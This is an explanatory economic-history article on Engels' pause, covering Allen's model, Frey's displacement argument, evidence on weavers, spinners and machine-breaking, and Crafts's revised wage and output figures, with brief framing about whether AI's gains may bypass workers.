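# Engels' pause and the warning that AI's gains may bypass workers

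## What is Engels' pause, and how did Robert Allen explain it?

In arguments about artificial intelligence and pay, Engels' pause is the standard historical example of new technology enriching a country while most of its workers gain little. Fortune (2026) compared the AI boom with the early 1800s, when British mills produced more goods than ever but, in the magazine's account, workers' pay stayed flat for more than 50 years.

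Engels' pause refers to the decades up to about 1840 when British output per worker rose much faster than real wages. The term comes from the economic historian Robert Allen, then at Oxford, who used it in the title of a 2007 working paper, *Engel's Pause*, and again in the 2009 journal article that later writers usually cite, *Engels' pause*.

Engels' pause is Allen's statistical finding, named after Friedrich Engels, who became Karl Marx's closest collaborator. Engels worked for his father's cotton firm in Manchester from 1842 to 1844 and published his first book, *Condition of the Working Class in England*, in Leipzig in 1845, aged 24. He argued that machinery had driven hand-workers from one trade after another, and that the nation's wealth had multiplied while the class of people who owned nothing but their labour had grown even faster. Engels described a decline rather than a standstill,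 because he thought the weavers of the old cottage industry had lived "far better" than the factory workers who came after them. He also did not see the recovery that Allen later found. In an 1892 preface, he granted that much of what he had described belonged to the past, but he reprinted there an 1885 article in which he conceded a permanent improvement for only two groups, factory hands and members of the big trade unions.

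### The measured gap

Labour productivity, or output per worker, is the value of all goods and services produced, adjusted for inflation and divided by the number of workers. A real wage is a money wage adjusted for inflation, and it depends on the deflator, the price index used for the adjustment. Dividing money wages by the prices of what workers buy (bread, rent, clothing) gives the real consumption wage, which measures living standards. Dividing them by the prices of what the economy produces gives the real product wage, which is needed to calculate labour's share, the part of national income paid to workers. The rest goes to owners of capital and land.

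Allen took his wage figures mainly from Charles Feinstein, who had estimated the average earnings of manual workers and the cost of living, and his output figures from Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Broken into shorter periods, the average growth rates per year look like this:

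| Period | Output per worker | Part due to capital per worker | Total factor productivity | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1.61% |

(Total factor productivity is growth in output that more labour, capital or land does not explain. A fourth component, land per worker, makes up the difference; it was slightly negative throughout because the workforce grew faster than the farmland.)

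Wages stood completely still for about thirty years, from 1800 to 1830. Popular accounts of fifty years or more of frozen pay include decades in which wages grew slowly. Output per worker grew modestly, by 46% over sixty years, or about 0.6% a year.

As wages lagged behind output, a larger share of income went to the owners of capital. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its old level around 1900. Capital's share rose from about 20% to over 40%. The rate of profit (profits divided by the value of the capital stock) was near 10% in the late eighteenth century and passed 20% by the mid-nineteenth. Rents rose slowly, and land's share of income shrank.

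These profit figures are less direct than the wage figures. Allen multiplied the average wage by the number of workers, added land rents, and treated the rest of GDP as profit, so underestimating wages would overstate profits by the same amount. He checked his results against a second profit series, based on income-tax returns, which follows much the same path, and against business records from cotton and wool firms, which imply returns in a similar range. He also recalculated the shares in current prices to avoid using different deflators for wages and output. Labour's share still fell, but less, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, later doubted that the period is a good example of fast labour-saving progress cutting labour's share.

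### The model

Allen wanted one mechanism that would produce both the pause and its end. He started from Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, in which an economy makes a single good, consumes part of it and invests the rest. His two main changes were to add land as an input and to make saving depend on who receives the income.

The first piece is a production function, a rule that turns inputs into output:

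Y = f(AL, K, T)

Y is GDP, L the number of workers, K the capital stock, T the area of farmland and A the level of technology. Because A multiplies L, technological progress is labour-augmenting, meaning that it raises output as if there were more workers. Under competition, each input earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit would add. The model has only one kind of worker, so it leaves out weavers losing their trade to machines, the loss at the centre of Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019).

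Next comes saving. Surviving household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen let all investment come out of profits and rents. Comparing investment with income shares from 1770 to 1913, he estimated that capitalists saved 19.6% of their income and landlords 13.8%. Total investment is then

I = (0.196 × capital's share + 0.138 × land's share) × Y

Each year, investment adds to the capital stock and 2.4% of the existing stock wears out. The saving rule ties growth to inequality, because shifting ten percentage points of national income from wages to profits raises the country's saving rate by about two points. That is a large increase for an economy that invested about 6% of its GDP in 1760 and 11% in the 1830s.

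The last ingredient is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can swap capital for labour. When it is near zero, they need both in fixed proportions. Allen put it at roughly 0.2 for Britain in 1810, and he gave two reasons for such a low figure. First, weavers in England and India used much the same looms in the 1760s although English wages were far higher, so there was evidently little room to save labour by choosing different equipment. Second, a great deal of investment went into housing and infrastructure, which each new urban job required in more or less fixed amounts. *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (Allen 2005), an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of Manchester, where the city had to be built as well as the spinning machines installed.

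In Allen's model, technology improves faster after 1800, and the economy behaves as if its workforce had suddenly grown. Capital becomes scarce relative to this larger "effective" workforce. Producers can't make do with less capital per effective worker, so they bid up the return on it, and profits take a larger share of income while wages stall. But capitalists save a fifth of what they earn, so higher profits lead to more investment. Eventually capital grows as fast as the effective workforce, the scarcity ends, and better technology then raises wages along with output.

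The scarcity step is the least intuitive, because it allows better technology to lower pay. A small calculation helps. It is this reference's own illustration, not Allen's, and it leaves out land. Hold the capital stock and the number of workers fixed, and let labour-augmenting technology improve by 1%. The wage then changes by

1 − (capital's share ÷ elasticity of substitution) per cent

The 1 is there because each worker now does the work of 1.01 workers. The second term is subtracted because there is now more effective labour relative to capital, so each unit of that labour earns less. If capital's share is 0.3 and the elasticity is 0.2, the wage changes by 1 − 0.3/0.2, a fall of 0.5%, while output per worker rises by 0.7% and the return on capital by 3.5%.

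If capital also grows, by a third of one per cent, the wage does not change while output per worker rises by 0.8%, a small version of Engels' pause. If capital grows by the full 1%, wages and output per worker both rise by 1%. The outcome for a country depends on how fast its capital grows relative to its technology.

The elasticity matters just as much. If it is 1, the wage rises by 0.7% even with no new capital, in step with output, so there is no pause. Allen therefore could not use the Cobb–Douglas production function, economists' usual choice, which fixes the elasticity at 1 and so keeps every input's share of income constant. He used the translog, a more flexible form in which the shares can change. At the other extreme, where machines can do without workers altogether, more capital does not necessarily raise wages. Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗* (2026) departs from Allen on this point when it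 discusses AI.

### How good is the fit?

Too few data survive for Allen to estimate the production function statistically. GDP estimates exist only for 1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860, with straight-line interpolation between them. Allen therefore calibrated the function by choosing parameters that reproduced the income shares of 1770 (68% for labour, 10% for capital and 22% for land) and 1860 (58%, 32% and 10%). Then he adjusted the growth of A, period by period, until simulated GDP matched actual GDP. This gave labour-augmenting progress of 0.4% a year up to 1801, 1.3% from 1801 to 1830 and 1.4% for most of the rest of the century. He derived the low elasticity from this calibration rather than assuming it.

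(The capital shares he entered, 10% and 32%, are well below the 20% and 40-odd per cent in his description of the historical record. Both pairs imply a shift of twenty points or so, but anyone quoting a level should say which pair it comes from. The 2005 version used 28% and 43%, partly because it counted the extra pay of salaried staff as capital income.)

The simulated wage follows the historical one closely, stagnating and then rising from around the middle of the nineteenth century. The simulated profit rate doubles between 1800 and 1840, as it did historically. Allen said these results independently confirmed the model because he had calibrated it without using any information about income distribution between 1770 and 1860.

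That is a bit generous, because the average wage is labour's share times output per worker, and Allen had matched both at each end of the period. The model was therefore almost certain to fit the wage in 1770 and 1860. His saving rates also draw on income shares from the years in between. The model did correctly reproduce the path between the two end points, which he had not matched in advance. The years from 1860 to 1913 are a harder test, since Allen did not use that period's income shares to set up the production function. The model reproduces the broad trends of those years but with larger errors, which Allen attributed to Britain's opening to foreign grain, foreign investment and mass emigration, none of which the model includes.

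### Marx, Malthus and the explanations Allen turned down

Economists of the time expected wages to stay flat, but for different reasons. Marx blamed labour-saving technology. Thomas Malthus thought technology would raise the demand for labour, but population growth would cancel the gain. Allen removed each cause from the model in turn.

When productivity growth is held at its pre-industrial rate, incomes don't grow and inequality doesn't change. When productivity grows at its actual rate but the population doesn't grow, output per worker and wages rise nearly together from 1770 to 1860, and the pause disappears. Population has such a large effect because, in the two-factor arithmetic, adding 1% more workers with capital and technology unchanged lowers the wage by 1.5%. The wage falls because the new workers need equipment and housing, and nobody has become more productive. A country that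 had to supply capital for both a fast-growing population and a new technology ran short of it.

Population growth alone, the Malthusian explanation, can't account for the pause, because Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860 and wages still rose. By then capital had caught up. Allen concluded that the pause required both population growth and technical progress, and that capital accumulation determined how much either one hurt wages.

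If a shortage of capital caused the pause, more saving should have helped. Allen tested this in the 2005 version by doubling the share of profits and rents that their owners saved from 1801 onwards. GDP in 1860 was only 7% higher, since extra capital adds little when technology has not advanced to match it. But workers did far better, with labour's share reaching 68% and the 1860 profit rate falling from 21% to 8%. In the model, then, Britain could have grown at about the same speed without the pause. Allen thought that private investors would never have saved that much, because their returns would have collapsed. When he instead doubled the pace of technical progress, 1860 GDP rose by 89%. Capital's share increased further, but wages began to rise sooner, and he concluded that faster progress was the workers' best chance in a market economy.

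The most obvious rival explanation came from W. Arthur Lewis, whose 1954 model of development also has two stages. In it, a countryside full of surplus workers supplies industry with labour at a subsistence wage, so pay stays flat until the surplus runs out. Allen liked the two stages and the emphasis on profits as the source of saving, but he did not think surplus labour explained Britain's flat wages. Only 36% of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75–80% in the countries Lewis had in mind. The poor law also slowed the move to the towns by paying men to stay in their villages. And British wages, though stagnant, were among the highest in Europe and Asia, which is hard to reconcile with a subsistence wage.

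Other historians had blamed the pause on bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars, which made food expensive at the start of the century, and on the Corn Laws (tariffs on imported grain), which kept it expensive until 1846. They credited cheap American wheat with raising real wages after 1870. Allen did not deny any of this, but he argued that these events were probably incidental, because a model without wars, tariffs or American wheat still produces a pause and a recovery at about the right dates. This argument is weaker than his case against Lewis. Showing that capital scarcity could have produced the pause by itself does not show that expensive food contributed little, especially since the wage series is money earnings divided by the cost of living, which rises with food prices.

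Another version of the war argument is that government borrowing might have deprived private industry of capital. Allen responded in his 2005 paper by citing Crafts's finding that private investment fell very little during the wars with France, because the propertied classes saved more to lend to the state. If so, the wars did not cause the shortage of capital, and the extra saving suggests that the propertied classes could have saved a good deal more in peacetime than they did.

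## Do labour-replacing machines hold down wages and cause a backlash?

In *The Technology Trap*, the Oxford economist Frey (2019) attributed the same stagnant decades to the kind of machine employers were buying. Frey calls a machine a replacing technology if it does a job in place of the worker, and an enabling technology if it makes workers more productive or creates new work for them. The power loom, which did the hand weaver's job, was a replacing technology, and factory electrification was an enabling one. The LSE review of the book quotes Frey's description of workers who produced and earned more with electric machinery, and whose unions bargained over the gains instead of rioting.

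In Frey's account, labour-replacing technology dominated the early Industrial Revolution. It destroyed artisan trades that had given adult men a decent living, and the new factory jobs mostly went to other people. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) report in *Political machinery* that early spinning machines were small and simple enough for children to tend, and that by the 1830s children made up about half of the textile workforce. They attribute the period's poor living standards to the destruction of handloom weaving and other manual trades.

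Allen argues that wages lagged because capital was scarce, so more investment would have raised them. Frey argues that they lagged because machines took over workers' tasks, so more investment in power looms ruined the weavers. The two explanations also imply different patterns of pay. A general shortage of capital should hold wages back in most trades, whereas displacement should cut pay severely in some trades and leave others unharmed. Both could have happened at once, and Frey and colleagues rely on Allen's later research for their account of the weavers' collapse.

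### The trap, and how Britain avoided it

The "trap" is a political one, in which people who would lose from a machine, or rulers who fear unrest, block it, and the country gives up the growth it would eventually have brought. Frey and colleagues think this is one reason economies grew so little for most of history. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, which Frey's political argument builds on, Mokyr (1992) gives the example of a Nuremberg coppersmith who invented an improved lathe in 1561. The city council, influenced by the metal-turners' guild, made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft, and then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one.

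England had similar laws. A statute of 1551 banned gig mills, machines for finishing woollen cloth, and officials enforced the ban until late in the eighteenth century. By then the government was losing patience with such rules, and Parliament repealed this one in 1809. Mokyr argues that British workers resisted machines as workers elsewhere did, but that Britain had the advantage of a government that consistently sided with innovators. He suspects that resistance succeeded more often in France, and that this may help explain why Britain industrialised first.

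Ministers supported mechanisation because they considered it critical to Britain's position in foreign trade. A *Book review* of *The Technology Trap* also mentions the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which moved English politics in industry's favour, and competition between states, which made governments more willing to permit new techniques. Few of the people who lost their trades could vote. Frey and colleagues ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to vote, though they concede that this cannot be tested by experiment.

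### Weavers and spinners

Handloom weavers are the standard example of a displaced trade, but machinery first made them prosperous. Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* describes how factory spinning in the 1780s produced large amounts of cheap yarn, which sharply increased demand for weavers. According to figures that Crafts collected, Britain had 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780, 240,000 in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. Because food prices had risen, a weaver in 1830 was worse off than one earning the same money wage in 1770.

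Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton had become one of the country's largest industries. They think the textile trades probably changed the mind of the economist David Ricardo, who had at first believed machinery would help workers.

The weavers' good years are hard to fit into Frey's distinction. The spinning machine replaced spinners but enabled weavers, so its classification depends on whose job one looks at. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, treats it as a case of automation in one sector raising demand for a related job that machines could not yet do. The timing of the weavers' decline also complicates the usual story. Pay peaked in 1805, yet 240,000 people were still weaving by hand in 1820. Some of the fall in pay may therefore have come from overcrowding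 in the trade, before the power loom drove most weavers out.

Hand-spinning was a much bigger loss, and economic historians have mostly ignored it. Before the factories, women spun wool, cotton and flax at home, often in the months when farms had no work for them. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the British population. In a 2026 journal article quoted in the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, Schneider wrote that the occupation had provided work for "nearly one in six women and children". Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, and the hand trade disappeared.

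No unemployment statistics exist for the period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. The main ones are Arthur Young's tours of England around 1770, Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor, and the replies of 1,563 parishes to the Poor Law Commission of 1834. Young found spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information, and work for women was widely available. In 1834, 34% of parishes reported little or irregular work for women, and another 14% reported none. All the places that appear in both Young's tours and the 1834 replies had lost spinning by 1834, and half had little or irregular work for women.

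Other changes in farming over those sixty years could account for part of the decline. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it by the commissioners. New factory jobs can't have absorbed many of the women. In 1851 less than 1% of the population worked in jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider can't say how many former spinners found other work.

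These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim in The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) that new technology has never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long. The magazine notes that the mix of occupations in Britain changed little before the 1850s, that unemployment was generally modest, and that the number of people in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. This rise in employment is compatible with Schneider's account, because a growing total can include many new jobs for men and few for the women who had lost theirs. Seasonal spinning at home also left fewer records than a man's full-time trade, so occupational data could easily miss its disappearance.

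### Can ruined trades explain a flat average?

The losses in these trades were severe, but Engels' pause concerns the average wage of a whole country. At least 4.5 million people were in work, so 240,000 weavers were at most about 5% of them. If the weavers had earned one and a half times the average wage at their peak, and then lost nearly three-quarters of their pay, the national average would have fallen by about 6%. This rough estimate, which is not Frey's, is well short of the gap in Allen's figures, on which wages in 1840 would have had to be 30% higher to have kept pace with output per worker since 1780.

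The spinners' lost earnings don't explain the gap. The losses reduced family incomes, but a woman who stops earning drops out of an average of earnings, and if she earned less than the average, her departure raises it. The mechanised industries also employed too few people to set the average by themselves. Crafts puts textiles, metals and machine-making together at only 13.4% of employment as late as 1851.

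Frey's explanation therefore holds only if displaced workers also pushed down pay in other trades. There is some evidence of this from Northamptonshire, where mechanised competitors ruined the worsted-cloth industry and former weavers flooded the county's farm labour market for decades. Farm work there paid only about twice what a person needed for bare subsistence. But one county is weak evidence for a national claim, and Frey and colleagues, who cite the case, acknowledge that nobody has individual records showing where displaced workers went across the country.

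Crafts has evidence on the other side. Lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, which suggests that the economy was creating new kinds of work while it destroyed old ones. This is weaker evidence that displaced workers moved up, because the working-class share barely changed over the same period, from 61.1% to 61.4%. Age and distance also kept new jobs out of reach for some workers, such as a fifty-year-old weaver, or a spinner in Suffolk when the clerk's job was in Manchester.

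The most plausible explanation combines Frey's emphasis on displacement with Allen's on scarce capital. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks for workers or enough extra hiring in complementary sectors. A country with little capital and a fast-growing population would have struggled to equip and house workers for those jobs. Displacement would then have determined who suffered most, and scarce capital would have limited the other work available. None of these studies measures how much displacement and scarce capital each contributed.

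### Machine-breaking

English workers attacked machines well before the Luddites. Sawyers burned down a mechanical sawmill in Limehouse in 1768, and rioters attacked textile machinery in Lancashire in 1779. The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1813. The government deployed 12,000 troops against them, which Frey and colleagues note was a larger army than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. According to Project Syndicate (2014), the authorities hanged or transported more than a hundred Luddites, and historians blame the uprising on a spell of high prices and falling wages. Mokyr also thinks hostility to machinery was only part of the cause.

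The Captain Swing riots of 1830–32 allow a better test, because threshing machines had reached some parishes but not others. Threshing grain by hand had supplied up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located the machines through advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and official farming surveys, then compared their locations with records of more than 3,000 Swing incidents. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 13.6% where they found no machine and 26.1% where they found one.

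That comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines in places prone to unrest, or if some third factor led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on heavy clay in Britain, so clay parishes had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to local unrest. Those parishes also had fewer Swing riots, although they had been no calmer than other parishes before 1830.

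The soil-based estimate is that each extra machine caused about 6.5 more riots, while the simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4. The larger number is hard to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. It is probably inflated because machines are missing from the data. Of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised any, so there may have been about nine machines for every one recorded. Dividing by nine gives about 0.7 extra riots per machine, which is still a substantial effect.

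The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer could leave for other work, and it was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land. Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolution in France also contributed. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match but the forest has to be dry.

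The Economist doubts that machines caused much of the unrest of the period. It says that riots in England were less frequent in the early 1800s than later in the century, when real wages were growing strongly, and that the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's votes, gained ground only once wages had begun to rise in the 1840s. This is a fair objection to the view that unrest is a simple response to flat pay, but a weaker one to Frey's claim that people riot when a machine takes their livelihood. A count of riots by period combines all causes, while Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with and without threshing machines in the same years. They also call the Swing riots the largest wave of unrest in English history, and these came in the last decade or so of the pause.

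Handloom weavers rioted in the 1820s but failed to slow the spread of the power loom. Mokyr does credit the Swing rioters with slowing the spread of threshing machines, and an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas affected by the Swing riots. The published article omits that finding, which is therefore weak evidence for a technology trap, and at most for a local one.

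### Robots and the 2016 election

Modern workers who lose out to automation can vote, and Frey, Berger and Chen tested whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the US presidency. They estimated exposure to robots in each of 722 local labour markets, based on the industries people worked in and the number of robots those industries added between 2011 and 2015. They then compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties.

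Republicans gained more where exposure to robots had risen more. Before any adjustments, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a gain of 2.0 percentage points. The figure fell to 0.5 points when the three researchers controlled for demographics, manufacturing, offshoring and Chinese imports, and compared only areas within the same state. To rule out recent local shocks, they also predicted exposure from each area's industries in 1980, which gave an estimate of 1.3 points. A second version, based on European robot adoption, was too imprecise to be useful with all the controls included.

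They used the 1.3-point estimate to calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won if robot exposure had grown 95% less than it did. The result is fragile, because even with that large a reduction she wins Pennsylvania, which she needed, by only 0.01 of a percentage point. If their results are scaled down to match the 0.5-point estimate, Trump keeps both Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and still wins the election. The evidence that robots are associated with the Republican swing is much stronger than the evidence that they decided the election.

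Support for Trump also falls short of a technology trap. He barely mentioned technology in the campaign, as Frey and colleagues acknowledge, and a vote for him was not a vote to restrict robots. They do cite more direct evidence of support for restrictions. In a 2017 Pew survey of 4,135 American adults, 58% wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper.

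## Did British wages really stand still while output rose?

Allen and Frey both set out to explain why real wages rose by only 12% between 1780 and 1840 while output per worker rose by 46%. Other economic historians have since challenged both numbers. Clark (2010), in *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008*, found that real wages grew faster than output per person, in which case there was no pause to explain. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, also found faster wage growth than Allen did, using the pay of men hired by the year. Crafts compared these estimates and corrected the output figure as well:

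| Measure | Source | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Real consumption wage | Feinstein, the figure usually quoted | 12% |
| | The series Allen used, according to Crafts | 18% |
| | Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| | Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker | Allen | 46% |
| | Crafts's correction of Allen | 39% |
| | Newer output data | 38.4% |

Depending on the estimates used, wage growth ranged from 34 percentage points behind output growth to 8 points ahead of it. The figures Crafts uses, 18% and 38.4%, leave a gap of about 20 points.

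### Where the figures come from

Allen quoted Feinstein's 12%, the best-known figure in the debate, but for his own graphs and model he used a revised price index, which according to Crafts raises the figure to 18%.

Allen built the revised index in a 2007 working paper, *Pessimism Preserved*, as part of an argument with Gregory Clark. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, followed building workers' wages over eight centuries, and his new consumer price index implied that workers did much better in the Industrial Revolution than Feinstein thought. Allen accepted some of Clark's price data as improvements and rejected others. An index combining the best of Clark's and Feinstein's was much closer to Feinstein's.

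Allen also tried Clark's index in his model. Wages still paused, though the shift against labour was smaller. Clark's claim that workers were the main winners therefore also depended on output having grown more slowly. He estimated that output per person grew by 29% between 1760 and 1860, against an earlier estimate by Crafts of 73%. Clark's figure is right only if Britain was richer in 1801 than the income-tax returns imply. He thought it was, because rents in Charity Commission records were higher than the tax assessments, which suggested widespread evasion.

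Allen's answer on this point is persuasive. The Charity Commission rents came from new leases, and a new lease costs more than the average one when prices are rising. Three estimates from the time also put national income between £204 million and £243 million, close to the standard figure of £232 million.

Humphries and Weisdorf criticised most long-run studies for multiplying a day's wage by an assumed 250 working days a year, which misses any change in how much people worked. They instead collected 6,800 payments to men on annual contracts and added the value of their board and lodging. They assumed that day labourers worked as many days as they needed to earn the same amount. On that assumption, the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution, and annual incomes rose faster than day rates. The criticism applies less to Feinstein,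 who estimated earnings rather than day rates. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either Clark's wage data or Humphries and Weisdorf's, and kept Allen's series for his own test.

Crafts found that Allen's sources, properly combined, give output growth of 39% rather than 46%. Allen's interpolation may explain most of the difference. A straight line from a GDP of £310 million in 1830 to £650 million in 1860 gives about £423 million for 1840, while the growth rate Crafts uses gives about £407 million. The newer figure of 38.4% comes from annual GDP estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015.

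### The price of bread and the price of cloth

Those annual estimates came with something Allen had lacked in 2009, a price index for everything the British economy produced. Labour's share of national income is the total wage bill divided by the money value of output:

(wage × workers) ÷ (price of output × output)

This is the same as the real product wage divided by output per worker. Allen had to use the real consumption wage instead, and the two measures moved very differently. Crafts gives these levels, with 1770 set at 100:

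| Measure | 1800 | 1820 | 1830 | 1840 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 113.8 | 115.9 | 124.7 | 143.9 | 154.3 |
| Real consumption wage | 109.3 | 111.6 | 114.3 | 127.1 | 148.9 |
| Real product wage | 104.2 | 112.2 | 124.3 | 139.8 | 165.3 |

To find labour's share in a later year, Crafts starts from its share in 1800, multiplies by the rise in the product wage and divides by the rise in output per worker. His starting point is 55.8%, Allen's own average for the 1790s. By 1840 the product wage had risen by a factor of 1.342 (139.8 ÷ 104.2) and output per worker by a factor of 1.265 (143.9 ÷ 113.8). So labour's share in 1840 was

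55.8% × 1.342 ÷ 1.265 = 59.2%

The consumption wage rose by a factor of only 1.163, which gives a labour share of 51.3% in the same formula. With the same money wages and output, labour's share either rises by about three points or falls by four and a half, depending on the price index. Allen's own estimate for the 1840s was 49%.

The two indices diverged because Britain exported a lot of cotton cloth and the price of cloth was falling sharply. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44%. Workers spent most of their wages on food and rent, whose prices did not fall as much. The average wage therefore rose quite fast relative to the price of what employers sold, but slowly relative to the price of what workers bought.

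### Whose share did profits take?

Profits did gain in Crafts's figures, but at the expense of landowners. Between 1770 and 1860, capital's share of national income rose from 17.2% to 31.3%, while the share going to land rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. Labour's share barely changed, from 61.0% to 60.2%.

Allen's later work supports the same conclusion. In 2019 he estimated income shares from social tables, in which contemporaries listed the country's classes with the number of families and the income of each. According to Crafts, these estimates put labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, while land's share fell by 7.8 percentage points and capital's rose by the same amount. Labour's share could have dipped between those dates, but the 1846 estimate is hard to reconcile with Allen's 2009 series, in which labour's share was still below 50% in the 1840s.

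Allen's calculation in current prices is awkward for Crafts because it needs no deflator and still shows labour's share falling by five points between 1801 and 1841. Both men used Feinstein's money wages, so this disagreement must come mostly from their estimates of money GDP. Crafts had the newer and more detailed series, but his estimates of labour's share rise from 59.2% in 1840 to 65.3% in 1850 and fall back to 60.2% in 1860, so a change of a few points is weak evidence of a trend. A large fall in labour's share after 1800 now looks unlikely, and a small rise is possible but far from certain.

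Labour's share more likely fell in the late eighteenth century, when Crafts has it dropping from 61.0% in 1770 to 55.8% in 1800. He suggests that "Engels' pause", as a description of labour's share, fits those decades better, and that the episode was shorter and shallower than economists had believed. Humphries and Weisdorf also find a low point of under 60% during early industrialisation, followed by a recovery to 65%. They link the low point to labour-saving machines, but in their series the decline began in the late sixteenth century, long before factories, from a peak of over 80%.

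Allen commented on a draft of Crafts's paper, but he does not seem to have published a reply. In June 2026, none of the works listed as citing Crafts's paper in the economics database IDEAS was titled as a response.

### Slow growth, and steam later still

If employers did not take a growing share from workers, wages must have risen slowly for some other reason. Crafts's main explanation is that there was little growth to share. Output per worker grew by 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830, half the rate in Allen's table. Even if all of that growth had gone into workers' purchasing power, real wages would have risen by less than 10% in thirty years.

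This also weakens Allen's explanation. His model depends on a sudden acceleration in technology after 1800, and in his own estimates total factor productivity growth does rise then, from 0.19% to 0.69% a year. In Crafts's estimates it rises only from 0.32% to 0.38%, and doesn't reach 0.64% until after 1830. A second method, which adds up the growth of wages, profits and rents, gives a somewhat clearer acceleration, from 0.35% to 0.54% and then 0.83%. Scarce capital may still have held wages back, but the acceleration that made it scarce was smaller than Allen thought.

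Steam power is Crafts's best example of how long the famous inventions took to matter. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but in 1830 Britain still had only about 165,000 horsepower of steam in use, which The Economist compares to roughly a thousand modern cars. Early low-pressure engines burned so much coal that few businesses could use them profitably. Between 1800 and 1830 steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. This rose to 0.20 points in 1830–1850 and peaked at 0.41 points in 1850–1870, when the pause was over. Steam engines can't have caused wages to stagnate in a period when they hardly affected the economy.

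*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) provides a newer productivity series. It estimates that English productivity grew by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. The later rate is about 0.5% a year, the same as the average of Crafts's two estimates for 1800–1860, though the paper dates the acceleration earlier than Crafts does, to around 1810.

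### Why living standards lagged anyway

Workers' purchasing power still lagged behind output. By Crafts's figures, output per worker rose 44% from 1770 to 1840, while the real consumption wage rose 27%. Most of that gap opened after 1820, when it was only four points. It reached seventeen points by 1840 and shrank to five by 1850.

Population growth is probably the biggest reason that wages rose so little. It increased from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year over the next half-century. Crafts calculates that this growth would have cut real wages by about 25% in the pre-industrial economy, so a rise of 12% by 1820 was a good result by that standard. Crafts and Mills (2022), who modelled the English economy from 1570 to 1850, estimate that real wages could hold steady with population growth of up to 0.4% a year before 1760 and up to 1.5% afterwards. In their simulations, wages grew slowly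 largely because of unexpected surges in population. Allen's own model partly supports this explanation, since the pause disappears from it when the population stops growing.

The Economist blames food prices. It argues from the product wage that employers paid workers "reasonably fairly", but that war and tariffs on imported grain made living expensive, so politicians were at fault rather than machines. A steady labour share supports the claim that employers as a group were not taking more and more from workers, though it can't show that pay was fair to begin with. The timing fits the tariff argument too. In the 1840s, the decade in which Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the real consumption wage rose by 17% and output per worker by 7%.

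But machines were partly responsible for the gap between the two price indices. They made British cloth cheap, and much of the saving went to foreign customers. Workers' wages could buy far more cotton than before, but that was little help to a family that spent most of its money on bread. A growing population also needed more food, which would have pushed up food prices even without tariffs.

### Errors on both sides

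All of these wage series, even Feinstein's, contradict the claim that British workers went fifty years without a pay rise. Frey compares output growth of 46% with wage growth of 12%, a ratio of 3.8, but the output figure is too high and the wage figure comes from a series Allen did not use. Crafts puts the ratio at 1.6 for 1770 to 1840. According to Crafts, Frey also wrote that profits doubled as a share of national income in the first four decades of the nineteenth century. In Allen's account, the rate of profit doubled, while the profit share rose by about half, from 25.9% to 38.5%.

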